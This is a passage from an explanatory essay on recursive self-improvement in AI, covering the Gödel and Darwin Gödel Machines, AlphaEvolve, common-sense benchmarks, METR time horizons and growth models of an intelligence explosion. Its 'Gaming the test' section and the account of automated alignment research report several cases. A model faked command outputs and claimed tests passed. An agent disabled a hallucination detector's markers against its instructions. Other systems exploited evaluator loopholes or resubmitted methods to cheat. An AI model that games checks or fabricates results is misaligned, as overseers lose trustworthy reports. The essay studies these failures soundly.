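In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that would never keep a bad change by mistake. He called it a Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel. In outline it works like this:

1. The machine starts with a description, in formal logic, of its hardware, its own code, its surroundings and the goal it should maximise.
2. While it does its ordinary work, one part of it searches for proofs.
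3. The search looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now would lead to better expected results than carrying on without it.
4. When the machine finds such a proof, it makes the rewrite.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) explains that the rewrite may alter any of the software, including the proof searcher. Because the proof compares the rewrite with continuing to search, the machine should not accept a small gain that would block a larger one, at least as far as its description of the world lets it predict.

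Almost no useful change can meet this standard. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that without restrictive assumptions, nobody can prove in practice that a change to an AI system will help. For example, a tool for running tests may help a program write software in one setup but confuse a language model working in another. No set of axioms describes how a particular model will react to a new tool, so the way to find out is to try it. Even where a proof exists, the machine might take longer to find it than anyone could wait. The proof would also be only as reliable as the description in the first step. To cover the everyday world, that description would need much of the knowledge that Lenat's team spent decades typing into Cyc.

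### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with an experiment. Their system improves a coding agent, which is a program that gives a language model instructions and tools so that it can work on software. The first version had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files, and the editor could only replace a whole file at a time. Each round has five steps:

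1. A fixed procedure picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to make that improvement.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets fifty more, and the most promising agents on the main test get another 140.
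5. Any agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The first step favours agents that score well and have few working offspring. An agent that solves half of its tasks starts with about ten times the chance of being chosen as one that solves a fifth of them, but their chances are about equal once the stronger agent has nine working offspring and the other still has none. Weaker agents can therefore still lead to something better, which partly avoids the trap in Minsky's Investment Principle. The best agent's line of descent included two versions that scored worse than their parents.

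After 80 rounds, the system's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The improvements were the kind a competent engineer would make. The agents gained an editor that could show selected lines and replace a single passage, a check that made them try again if they had changed only test files, and a step that produced several solutions and had a model choose the best. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

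The language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench), the tests and the procedure for choosing parents stayed the same throughout. Zhang and colleagues also ran weaker versions of the system to find out which parts mattered. The Polyglot scores here are for a sample of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
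| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The latest agent is always the parent, with no archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version in which the starting agent makes every change is the most informative about an intelligence explosion, because improving an agent doesn't help it find the next improvement, so gains can't compound. This version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. By this measure, about a third of the full system's gain came from agents getting better at improving themselves. The version without compounding also levelled off early, while the full system was still producing better agents after round 56. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have continued to improve.

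Human designers had already done about as well with the same model. OpenHands, an open-source agent, solved 51 per cent of the same SWE-bench tasks. Some of the system's discoveries also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the final agent solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks, while the starting agent solved 19 per cent. But the best Polyglot agent, which the system had developed with OpenAI's o3-mini, improved the scores of two Claude models by little more than one point. Some of the system's changes may have fixed weaknesses specific to one model.

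Zhang and colleagues admit that the underlying model limits what the system can do. They suggest that later versions might rewrite their own training programs to produce a new model, but did not try this because of the cost. Newer models soon improved results more than the rewriting had. In November 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 81 per cent on the full benchmark from which these tasks came.

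### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, comes closer to affecting the model itself, because it has improved some of the programs Google uses to train the Gemini models that AlphaEvolve runs on. A user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is code that scores each new version. Gemini models propose edits, and AlphaEvolve runs the edited programs, stores the promising ones, and shows them to the models in later rounds.

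Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report that AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best earlier method, based on work Volker Strassen published in 1969, needed 49. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to Google's machines, which recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing capacity.

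The most important result for self-improvement is that AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, used in training Gemini. The kernel became 23 per cent faster on average, which cut the total training time by 1 per cent. It must therefore have taken up only about 5 per cent of the training time, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than that. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1 per cent. Novikov and colleagues called such gains "moderate" and said that one turn of this feedback loop takes months.

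A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next chips. In two days it had found better rules for deciding what to keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. These gains are much larger than 1 per cent, and they show that the method works on many problems. But they are separate successes selected by the company, and they do not show that each improvement made the next one easier to find.

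*CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems, so the method does not depend on Google's private models.

### The successors of 2026

Several newer systems change parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine that were fixed or simple. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates a possible parent by how well its descendants do as a group, since a mediocre agent may be good at producing better ones, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) notes that earlier systems based each edit on one agent's attempt at one task. Its system compares several agents' attempts at the same task, which makes it easier to see which behavior led to success.

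A system called Hyperagents goes further, because it can edit the procedure that produces the modifications. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) attributes gains in more than one field to this approach. This is a real advance on Eurisko, whose attempts to edit its own control code always caused bugs, and it is probably due in large part to language models' much better command of programming. Dream-RSI, by contrast, leaves the coding agent unchanged and improves only the strategy for exploring new ideas, which it practises by replaying records of earlier searches.

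Scores have also risen. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 56.7 per cent on a sample of 60 SWE-bench tasks. A system by Liu and colleagues scored 78.3 per cent on the same sample and 93.3 per cent on Polyglot, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model. The systems used different language models, so the scores don't show which method of self-improvement is best. With only 60 tasks, luck alone could also move a score by about ten points in either direction. The Polyglot score has less than seven points left to rise, so it will level off even if the system keeps improving, and someone will have to supply a harder test to measure further progress.

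### Gaming the test

A self-improving program keeps whatever its test rewards, which may differ from what its builders wanted. One of the first heuristics that Eurisko made soon had a Worth rating close to the maximum, and at first Lenat's team could not see why. They found that whenever another heuristic made a valuable conjecture, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. The heuristics could edit any part of Eurisko, including any safeguard against such tricks, so the team finally put a small part of the code where the heuristics could not change it.

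Zhang and colleagues met the same problem when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop a model from inventing its results. When Claude's input became very long, it sometimes wrote a command and its output as ordinary text without running anything. In one such record, it described six tests and reported that all had passed. The researchers had the program put special markers in the record of every real command. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a command. The top score was 2.0.

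One agent scored 1.67 without cheating, partly by removing invented results from the text. Another got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by stopping the program from writing the markers the detector looked for, even though its instructions said not to change them. The researchers had already hidden the checking code from the agents because such cheating happened more often when the agents could see it.

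AlphaEvolve can find mistakes in its evaluator even though it does not edit the evaluator's code. The mathematician Terence Tao, who has used it on many problems, found it extremely good at exploiting loopholes in the code that checked its answers, for example through degenerate solutions or approximations that the checker scored too generously. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards needed to guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

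A stronger search makes this problem worse. If a test wrongly approves one bad version in ten thousand, a person who tries twenty will probably never find one, but a program that tries a hundred thousand will find about ten. One defence is to keep part of the test secret. A system called AIDE² keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation. This makes cheating harder, but someone outside the system must write the hidden test and keep it secret.

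### What common sense contributed

Eurisko won two tournaments with almost no common sense. Its simulator could determine which fleet won a battle, which was enough to correct many foolish proposals. People also supplied the tests for the newer systems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides AlphaEvolve's evaluator, and Google Research's *A New Era of Discovery* (2026) describes a related system, ERA, that starts from "a well-defined problem and a scoring system". All of these programs depended heavily on a reliable measure of success.

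Broad knowledge makes the proposals better. FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve, used small models trained only on code and needed millions of proposals per problem. AlphaEvolve uses much more capable general models and needs only thousands. The models explain only part of this difference, because AlphaEvolve also gives them more information about the problem and earlier attempts. But Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did better as the underlying model improved, whereas FunSearch had gained nothing from larger models. The general models' knowledge includes a great deal of programming expertise as well as common sense, and the experiments do not separate the effects of the two.

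A machine with common sense might still need people to write its tests, because being able to recognise a fake improvement does not ensure that it will check for one. Any adult can see that claiming credit for someone else's discovery is not a discovery, and that removing the markers does not stop a model from inventing results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could probably have explained this too, but the agent that ran on it removed the markers anyway. Nothing in the system required it to check whether a higher score meant a better program. In Minsky's terms, it had the knowledge but no critic to apply it at the right moment.

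Even with such a critic, the machine would need a way to recognise a better mind. Anna can use common sense to judge whether a wardrobe has reached the bedroom undamaged, but not whether one way of training a neural network will produce a more capable model than another. AI researchers usually can't tell either until they have run the experiment, and designing one whose result they can trust takes a good deal of skill.

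## Common sense and research skill in today's models

The 1970 prediction assumes that a machine with common sense would soon become good at AI research. The history of language models is the nearest thing to a test of this assumption. It is an imperfect test, because models learn programming and everyday facts from the same text, but it shows roughly when models gained each ability and what their developers did in between.

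### How machines solved the Winograd schema

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense and named it after Terry Winograd, who wrote the block-stacking program that Minsky discussed. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, where the change alters what a pronoun refers to. The best-known pair is:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too big.
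- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too small.

"It" means the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. To work this out, a reader has to know that large things don't fit into small containers, because the two sentences have the same grammatical structure. Levesque also wanted questions that a program couldn't answer by counting which words tend to occur together. "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators" would make a bad question, since "lions" and "predators" often appear together.

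At a contest in 2016, the best program got 58 per cent of similar questions right, which is not much better than guessing. Two years later, Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le of Google reached 64 per cent on a standard set of 273 questions with a very simple method. They replaced the pronoun with each possible answer and chose the sentence that a language model rated more probable. In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues collected about 44,000 new problems of the same type in a dataset called WinoGrande. They trained the model RoBERTa on it, and RoBERTa then scored 90 per cent on the original 273. People score between about 92 and 97 per cent, depending on the study.

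Some of this success came from flaws in the questions. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found in 2018 that word associations were enough to answer 37 of the 273. In one, a tree has crashed through a roof and the owner needs to get "it" repaired. People often write about repairing roofs and hardly ever about repairing trees, so a program can get this right without understanding what happened. Some models also gave the same answer after the researchers swapped two names in a sentence, which should have reversed the answer. The questions were also on the Web. OpenAI found 132 of them in the training text of its 2020 model GPT-3, although removing those questions from the test lowered the model's score only slightly.

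Another popular test, HellaSwag, describes the start of an everyday activity and gives four possible endings to choose from. In March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 95.3 per cent, compared with 95.6 for humans. But in *What the HellaSwag?* (2025), Pavel Chizhov and colleagues replaced the description with meaningless filler text, and the models they tested still chose the same ending as before more than 65 per cent of the time. Many of the wrong endings were evidently so badly written that a model could reject them without knowing the activity.

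These flaws make the scores overstate what models understood, but don't explain the whole rise. Models since GPT-4 usually solve new schemas too, including ones a user has just made up, and can explain their answers.

### Everyday questions that strong models missed

Current models do very well on written questions about ordinary objects. In November 2025 Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 93.4 per cent on Global PIQA, a test in about a hundred languages where the model must choose which of two ways of doing a practical task would work.

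Today's models do worse when a question contains a distraction. SimpleBench, a 2024 set of more than 200 such questions, includes one about a cook who drops ice cubes into a frying pan over several minutes while frying an egg. It includes enough numbers for an algebra problem, but the task is to say how many whole ice cubes are left in the pan at the end. The sensible answer is none, because they melt. A small group of ordinary people averaged 83.7 per cent on the test. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7 per cent in autumn 2024, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4 per cent in November 2025.

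An even simpler question spread online in February 2026. If someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should they walk or drive? The company Opper put this to 53 models, and 42 recommended walking, usually because the distance was short. When Opper asked each model ten times, only five were right every time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten. However, more than a quarter of the people in a large survey also said to walk, so the question probably measures attention as much as knowledge.

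The gap between models and people is larger on videos. In June 2025 researchers at Meta published *IntPhys 2*, a test built from short computer-generated scenes. In some of them, an object vanishes behind a screen, changes shape there or passes through something solid. Infants look longer at events like these, which psychologists take as a sign of surprise. Adults nearly always told the possible scenes from the impossible ones, but most of the models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A model can therefore explain that solid objects don't pass through each other and still fail to notice when one does in a video.

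Newer models have overtaken people on some tests of unfamiliar situations. Ifeng's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model to score 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. On the 25 public games, it needed 64 per cent fewer actions than the human baseline. But early testers were unhappy with it, and one had it work on a large programming project for seven days without progress. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) says it solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user wants. This is one commentator's opinion, though it matches most of the early feedback. Working out what another person wants is a large part of common sense, and Singh built EM-ONE's two robots partly to study it.

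### How long a task a model can finish

It is hard to translate a score on a research test into an amount of useful work. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, therefore compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, which METR calls the 50 per cent time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to estimate it:

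1. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert.
2. The model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the model's chance of success at each task length.
4. The time horizon is the length at which this chance is 50 per cent.

For example, if a model has a time horizon of 16 hours and its odds of success double each time the task length halves, it would complete about 67 per cent of 8-hour tasks and 80 per cent of 4-hour tasks. These task lengths are the time a person would need, and the model may finish much sooner.

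On the original tasks, time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and METR (2026) confirmed this rate when it revised the tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doubling time has fallen to about 3.6 months, so time horizons grow tenfold each year. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, most of which involve software and have answers that a program can check. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

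Today's models do less well on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find improvement on tasks like these, but from a lower starting point.

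Results from inside AI companies are less impressive than METR's. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes figures that OpenAI published in November. Its agents, working without help, completed 46 per cent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex programming tasks on the code that runs finished models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared companies' internal figures with forecasts that extend METR's trend. At 80 per cent reliability, the forecast time horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI had measured and 41 times as long as Google's.

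Part of this gap may come from the forecasts, which convert scores on other tests into time horizons before METR has measured the models. Real work is also harder than a test task of the same length. A test task comes with clear instructions and everything needed to complete it, while an engineer at a company has to find out which of several old programs still matters and what a colleague meant by a vague request. This takes the same kind of understanding Mowshowitz found lacking in Astra.

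### Agents that did alignment research

Some experiments have given models whole research projects. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested agents on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Their job was to find training methods that reduced one of ten kinds of bad behavior in a small model, such as deception, flattery or inventing facts. The system worked like this:

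1. Four agents surveyed the existing research.
2. Five others then worked in parallel. Each proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor, also running on Claude, read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five tests and posted the score where all the agents could see it.
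6. The agents used what they had learned to propose new methods, for up to 48 hours.

The score was the geometric mean of the shares of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each test. An agent therefore couldn't score well if it neglected one of the tests. For example, a method that achieved 90 per cent of the possible improvement on two tests and 1 per cent on a third would score about 20 per cent (the cube root of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01), whereas an ordinary average would be about 60 per cent.

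The best methods reduced all ten kinds of bad behavior and also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on larger models. Chen and colleagues then compared these methods with ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who covered seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. When Chen and colleagues gave other agents a human idea to start from, those agents did no better than agents that chose their own direction. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while each human researcher was paid $150 an hour.

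The comparison was unequal. The people had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and revise it. There were only about four human ideas per problem, while the agents' best method was the top scorer of roughly 150 that the program had evaluated. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the small model's general abilities. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct contest. The result does show that an agent can search through methods quickly and cheaply once somebody has built a good test. They also found cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, including agents that resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score.

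In an earlier study, from April 2026, Anthropic gave agents the more open problem of how a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one. If the weak model gets 60 per cent of questions right, and the strong one would get 80 per cent after training on correct answers, a method that recovers half of this gap brings the strong model to 70 per cent. Two human researchers recovered 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But their method did not transfer well to Anthropic's full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and how to score it.

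### Choosing what to work on

In both experiments, people chose the problem. Researchers call the ability to choose well "research taste", and several tests from 2026 try to measure it. For one of them, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then rescored the proposals. The test uses only the 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. A model has to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred.

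Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, at 60 per cent. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would score 77 per cent. Nearly all the models scored so close to 50 per cent that they may have been guessing. Even Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, scored near 50 per cent.

With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between about 40 and 60 per cent, so the scores are little evidence of which model has the best judgement. The human standard is also weak, because the researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time before their discussions, and nobody has yet carried out the proposals to see which were better. But the test does show that models can improve enormously at coding without coming to share experts' judgement about research.

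*IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models read the research literature up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals, then compared these with the papers that people published in 2026. The models chose much the same topics and general methods as people but rarely the same concrete approaches. An idea can be good even if nobody else had it, but when experts reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which, they gave the lowest ratings to the proposals whose ideas no human paper shared. The models trailed people most in how likely the experts thought their ideas were to succeed.

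Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports faster progress on smaller decisions. Anthropic tested models on 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. Each model saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step, and another model, which could see how things had turned out, judged whether the proposal was better than the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5's proposals were judged better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the models' proposals were judged better only about 20 per cent of the time. The models are therefore better at avoiding a known mistake than at matching a researcher who is doing well, though they could still be useful as a second opinion.

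### How much faster research has become

AI companies say that models already speed up their research, but the size of the speedup is hard to measure. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its programs in May 2026, and that a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the gain in productivity was almost certainly smaller than the increase in code.

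Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the eightfold increase implies. If engineers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as planning, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, then even instant coding would only double their output. An eightfold increase means one of these assumptions is wrong. Perhaps engineers now write a lot of code they would not have bothered with before, in which case research speeds up much less than coding. Or trying something out in code may have replaced some of the planning, in which case the gain could be large. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

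Surveys of staff are not much more reliable. In March 2026, 130 people on Anthropic's research teams gave a median estimate that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. In a METR experiment with the tools of early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they had taken 19 per cent longer than without it. Better tools have probably changed that result, but people probably still find it hard to judge their own speed. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and for the vagueness and framing of its questions.

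The most direct evidence comes from METR staff who studied Anthropic's internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports their conclusion that the abilities of Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of this acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Outsiders therefore can't check the figure, though METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

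OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and judge the results. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

Many researchers had expected roughly this order of events. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen described a path on which models first become very good at programming, then take over parts of research, and finally run whole projects. Their predictions about what would follow diverged, and academics were more sceptical about explosive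 growth than researchers at the leading companies. Twenty of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But Field and colleagues had invited 182 people, and those who agreed to an interview may have been unusually interested in the subject.

### The order of events

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2019 | RoBERTa scores 90 per cent on the original Winograd schemas, close to the human score |
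| March 2023 | GPT-4 matches people on HellaSwag |
| March 2024 | Claude Opus 3 has a time horizon of about four minutes |
| Early 2025 | The best time horizon passes one hour, and code output per engineer at Anthropic begins to rise |
| From October 2025 | Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as before, by METR's estimate |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro comes within about seven points of the human score on SimpleBench |

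By the usual tests, models had something like human common sense by early 2023. They did not noticeably speed up AI research until two years later, after much more training. Developers rewarded models for correct answers in mathematics and programming, and gave them practice using tools, running programs and correcting their own mistakes over many steps. According to Newsroom America, this kind of training, known as reinforcement learning, produced much of the progress in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction, and models have also improved least in research taste.

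### Whether common sense was sufficient

These dates suggest that common sense is not sufficient. GPT-4 could explain why a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase, and it had been trained on a great deal of writing about AI, but it did not educate itself to the level of a genius within a few months. Users couldn't alter the model, so it arguably never had the chance, but they did try to let it work alone. In spring 2023, thousands of them ran Auto-GPT, a program that had GPT-4 set its own subtasks, search the Web and run code in a loop. It often repeated itself or got stuck on a minor step. A year later, Claude Opus 3 could still manage only tasks that take a person about four minutes, which is too short for much research. These models lacked the ability to manage a long task, the second of the five requirements, more than they lacked everyday knowledge.

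A better defense of the 1970 prediction is that GPT-4 did not have common sense. If its scores partly reflected flaws in the tests, a stricter test would give a later date for common sense. On SimpleBench, models rose from about half the human score in autumn 2024 to about nine-tenths of it in November 2025. Research at Anthropic sped up just then, so by this test common sense and research skill arrived together, as the prediction suggests they would.

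This reply could be right, but the timing doesn't show that one ability caused the other. The same training could have improved both. A model that has learned to reason for longer and check its work will do better on both trick questions about ice cubes and programming tasks. Developers were also adding computing power. At the usual growth of about fourfold a year, the largest training runs would have used about 16 times as much computing in early 2025 as in early 2023. More computing improves nearly every ability, so common sense and research skill would rise together even if neither depended on the other.

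An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Developers could remove everything about programming and AI from a model's training text, train it until it matched an ordinary adult on strict tests of common sense, and then give it a library and a computer. If it became a good AI researcher without further help, the claim that common sense is sufficient would look much stronger. Companies have little reason to try this, because the model would be expensive to train and have little commercial use.

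### Whether it was necessary

The record also suggests that a machine can do advanced research, such as writing a faster program or finding a better training method, without complete common sense. In 2025 AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 models to improve Google's chips and training programs, while even the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash could barely tell a possible physical event from an impossible one. Astra can solve problems that most experts cannot, yet it often misunderstands what its users want.

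But people supplied some of the common sense in these projects by choosing the problems, building the tests and noticing when a result made no sense. In Chen and colleagues' study, for example, a person decided that deception was worth reducing and that a model which had forgotten its arithmetic was not an improvement. The evidence therefore shows that incomplete common sense is enough for a research assistant, but no one yet knows whether it would be enough for a machine that improves itself without people to correct it.

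Reliability may be most of what models are missing. GPT-5 answered the car wash question correctly seven times out of ten, so it evidently had the knowledge it needed. An adult who knows that a car has to be at the car wash may also get the question wrong in a survey, but would be very unlikely to walk there to wash a real car. If common sense includes applying everyday knowledge every time it is needed, models have only part of that skill, even though they have the knowledge.

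Small differences in reliability have large effects on long tasks. Suppose that each step of a task has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal mistake and that the model never notices its mistakes. It then has an even chance of completing about 69 steps (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5). If the chance of a mistake falls to 0.1 per cent, the number rises to about 690. A tenfold improvement in reliability therefore makes the time horizon about ten times as long, which matches a year of growth on METR's trend, even though the model has learned no new facts. Real models notice some of their mistakes, and noticing more has the same effect as making fewer. Some of the recent growth in research skill could therefore be common sense becoming reliable. The usual tests would hardly show this, because their questions are short and a model that is right 99 per cent of the time scores almost the same as one that is right 99.9 per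 cent of the time.

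## When each improvement speeds up the next

An improvement to a machine's program contributes little to an intelligence explosion unless it also makes the machine better at finding the next improvement. Hall (2007) pointed out in *Self-improving AI* that this won't necessarily happen even when a machine is as capable as the people who built it and can do their job. If people can eventually build a machine exactly as intelligent as themselves, that machine can also build one as intelligent as itself, and so can every machine after it, but they may all stay at the same level forever.

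Hall, a computer scientist, asked whether there is a level of ability above which a mind can improve itself without limit. Many AI researchers dismissed this idea as the "bootstrap fallacy", after decades in which programs such as Eurisko improved for a while and then stopped. Chimpanzees learn a good deal but will never build a chimpanzee-level AI, and individual people don't improve themselves exponentially. The scientific community has done much better, and Hall saw no upper limit to what it can learn. He concluded that a machine able to do the work of the whole community could improve without limit, but thought the average individual might be just below that level.

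### Chalmers's premise

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers added the premise that Good's argument lacked. His "proportionality thesis" is that any gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. If this is true, the first machine only needs to be somewhat more intelligent than people. Each machine will then design a successor that is more intelligent by at least as large a proportion, until the machines far surpass people.

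If every machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 73rd is about a thousand times as intelligent as the original designers, assuming intelligence can be meaningfully measured this way. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, no machine will ever be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the designers.

Chalmers supported the thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He argued that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average human was fairly small, but large enough that Turing could design a computer while the average human could design nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad objected in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that this example comes from the very start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show that large gains would continue. He also argued that Chalmers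 confused intelligence with the ability to design machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. If so, a machine could become more generally intelligent without becoming much better at AI research.

The proportionality thesis also leaves out how long each generation takes. If each took a year, a thousandfold gain would take 73 years, far longer than the few months in the *Life* quotation. To find out whether the pace would increase, researchers need a model of how fast each improvement arrives.

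### The standard model

Economists have long used an equation for how research produces new technology, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI. Leaving out constants, it is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × R^λ

The left side is the speed at which software improves. The symbols on the right mean:

- **A** is the level of the software. One way to measure it is by how many copies of an AI system a fixed set of chips can run.
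- **R** is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- **λ** (lambda) measures how well added effort pays. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work.
- **β** (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a given effort produces half as much percentage growth each time A doubles. If β is 0, it always produces the same percentage growth.

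If the number of human researchers stays the same, growth slows for any β above zero. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so R is proportional to A, and we can set R = A. The equation becomes dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β), and dividing by A gives a percentage growth rate of A^(λ−β). When A doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

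The table starts each case with a doubling that takes 12 months.

| Doubling | λ = 1, β = 0.5 | λ = β | λ = 0.5, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 34 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| First ten together | about 40 months | 10 years | about 75 years |

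Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as good. If the first doubling takes 12 months, then with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, each later doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before, and even an endless series of them would take only 12/(1 − 0.707), or about 41 months. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Even with full automation, therefore, progress accelerates only if the ratio λ/β, which measures the returns to research, is above 1.

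### Why nothing real reaches infinity

In the accelerating case, A becomes infinite after 41 months. The first ten doublings take nearly 40 months, and the infinitely many that follow take less than six weeks in total. The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone who works on these models believes this will happen. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains why the model has to fail before A becomes infinite.

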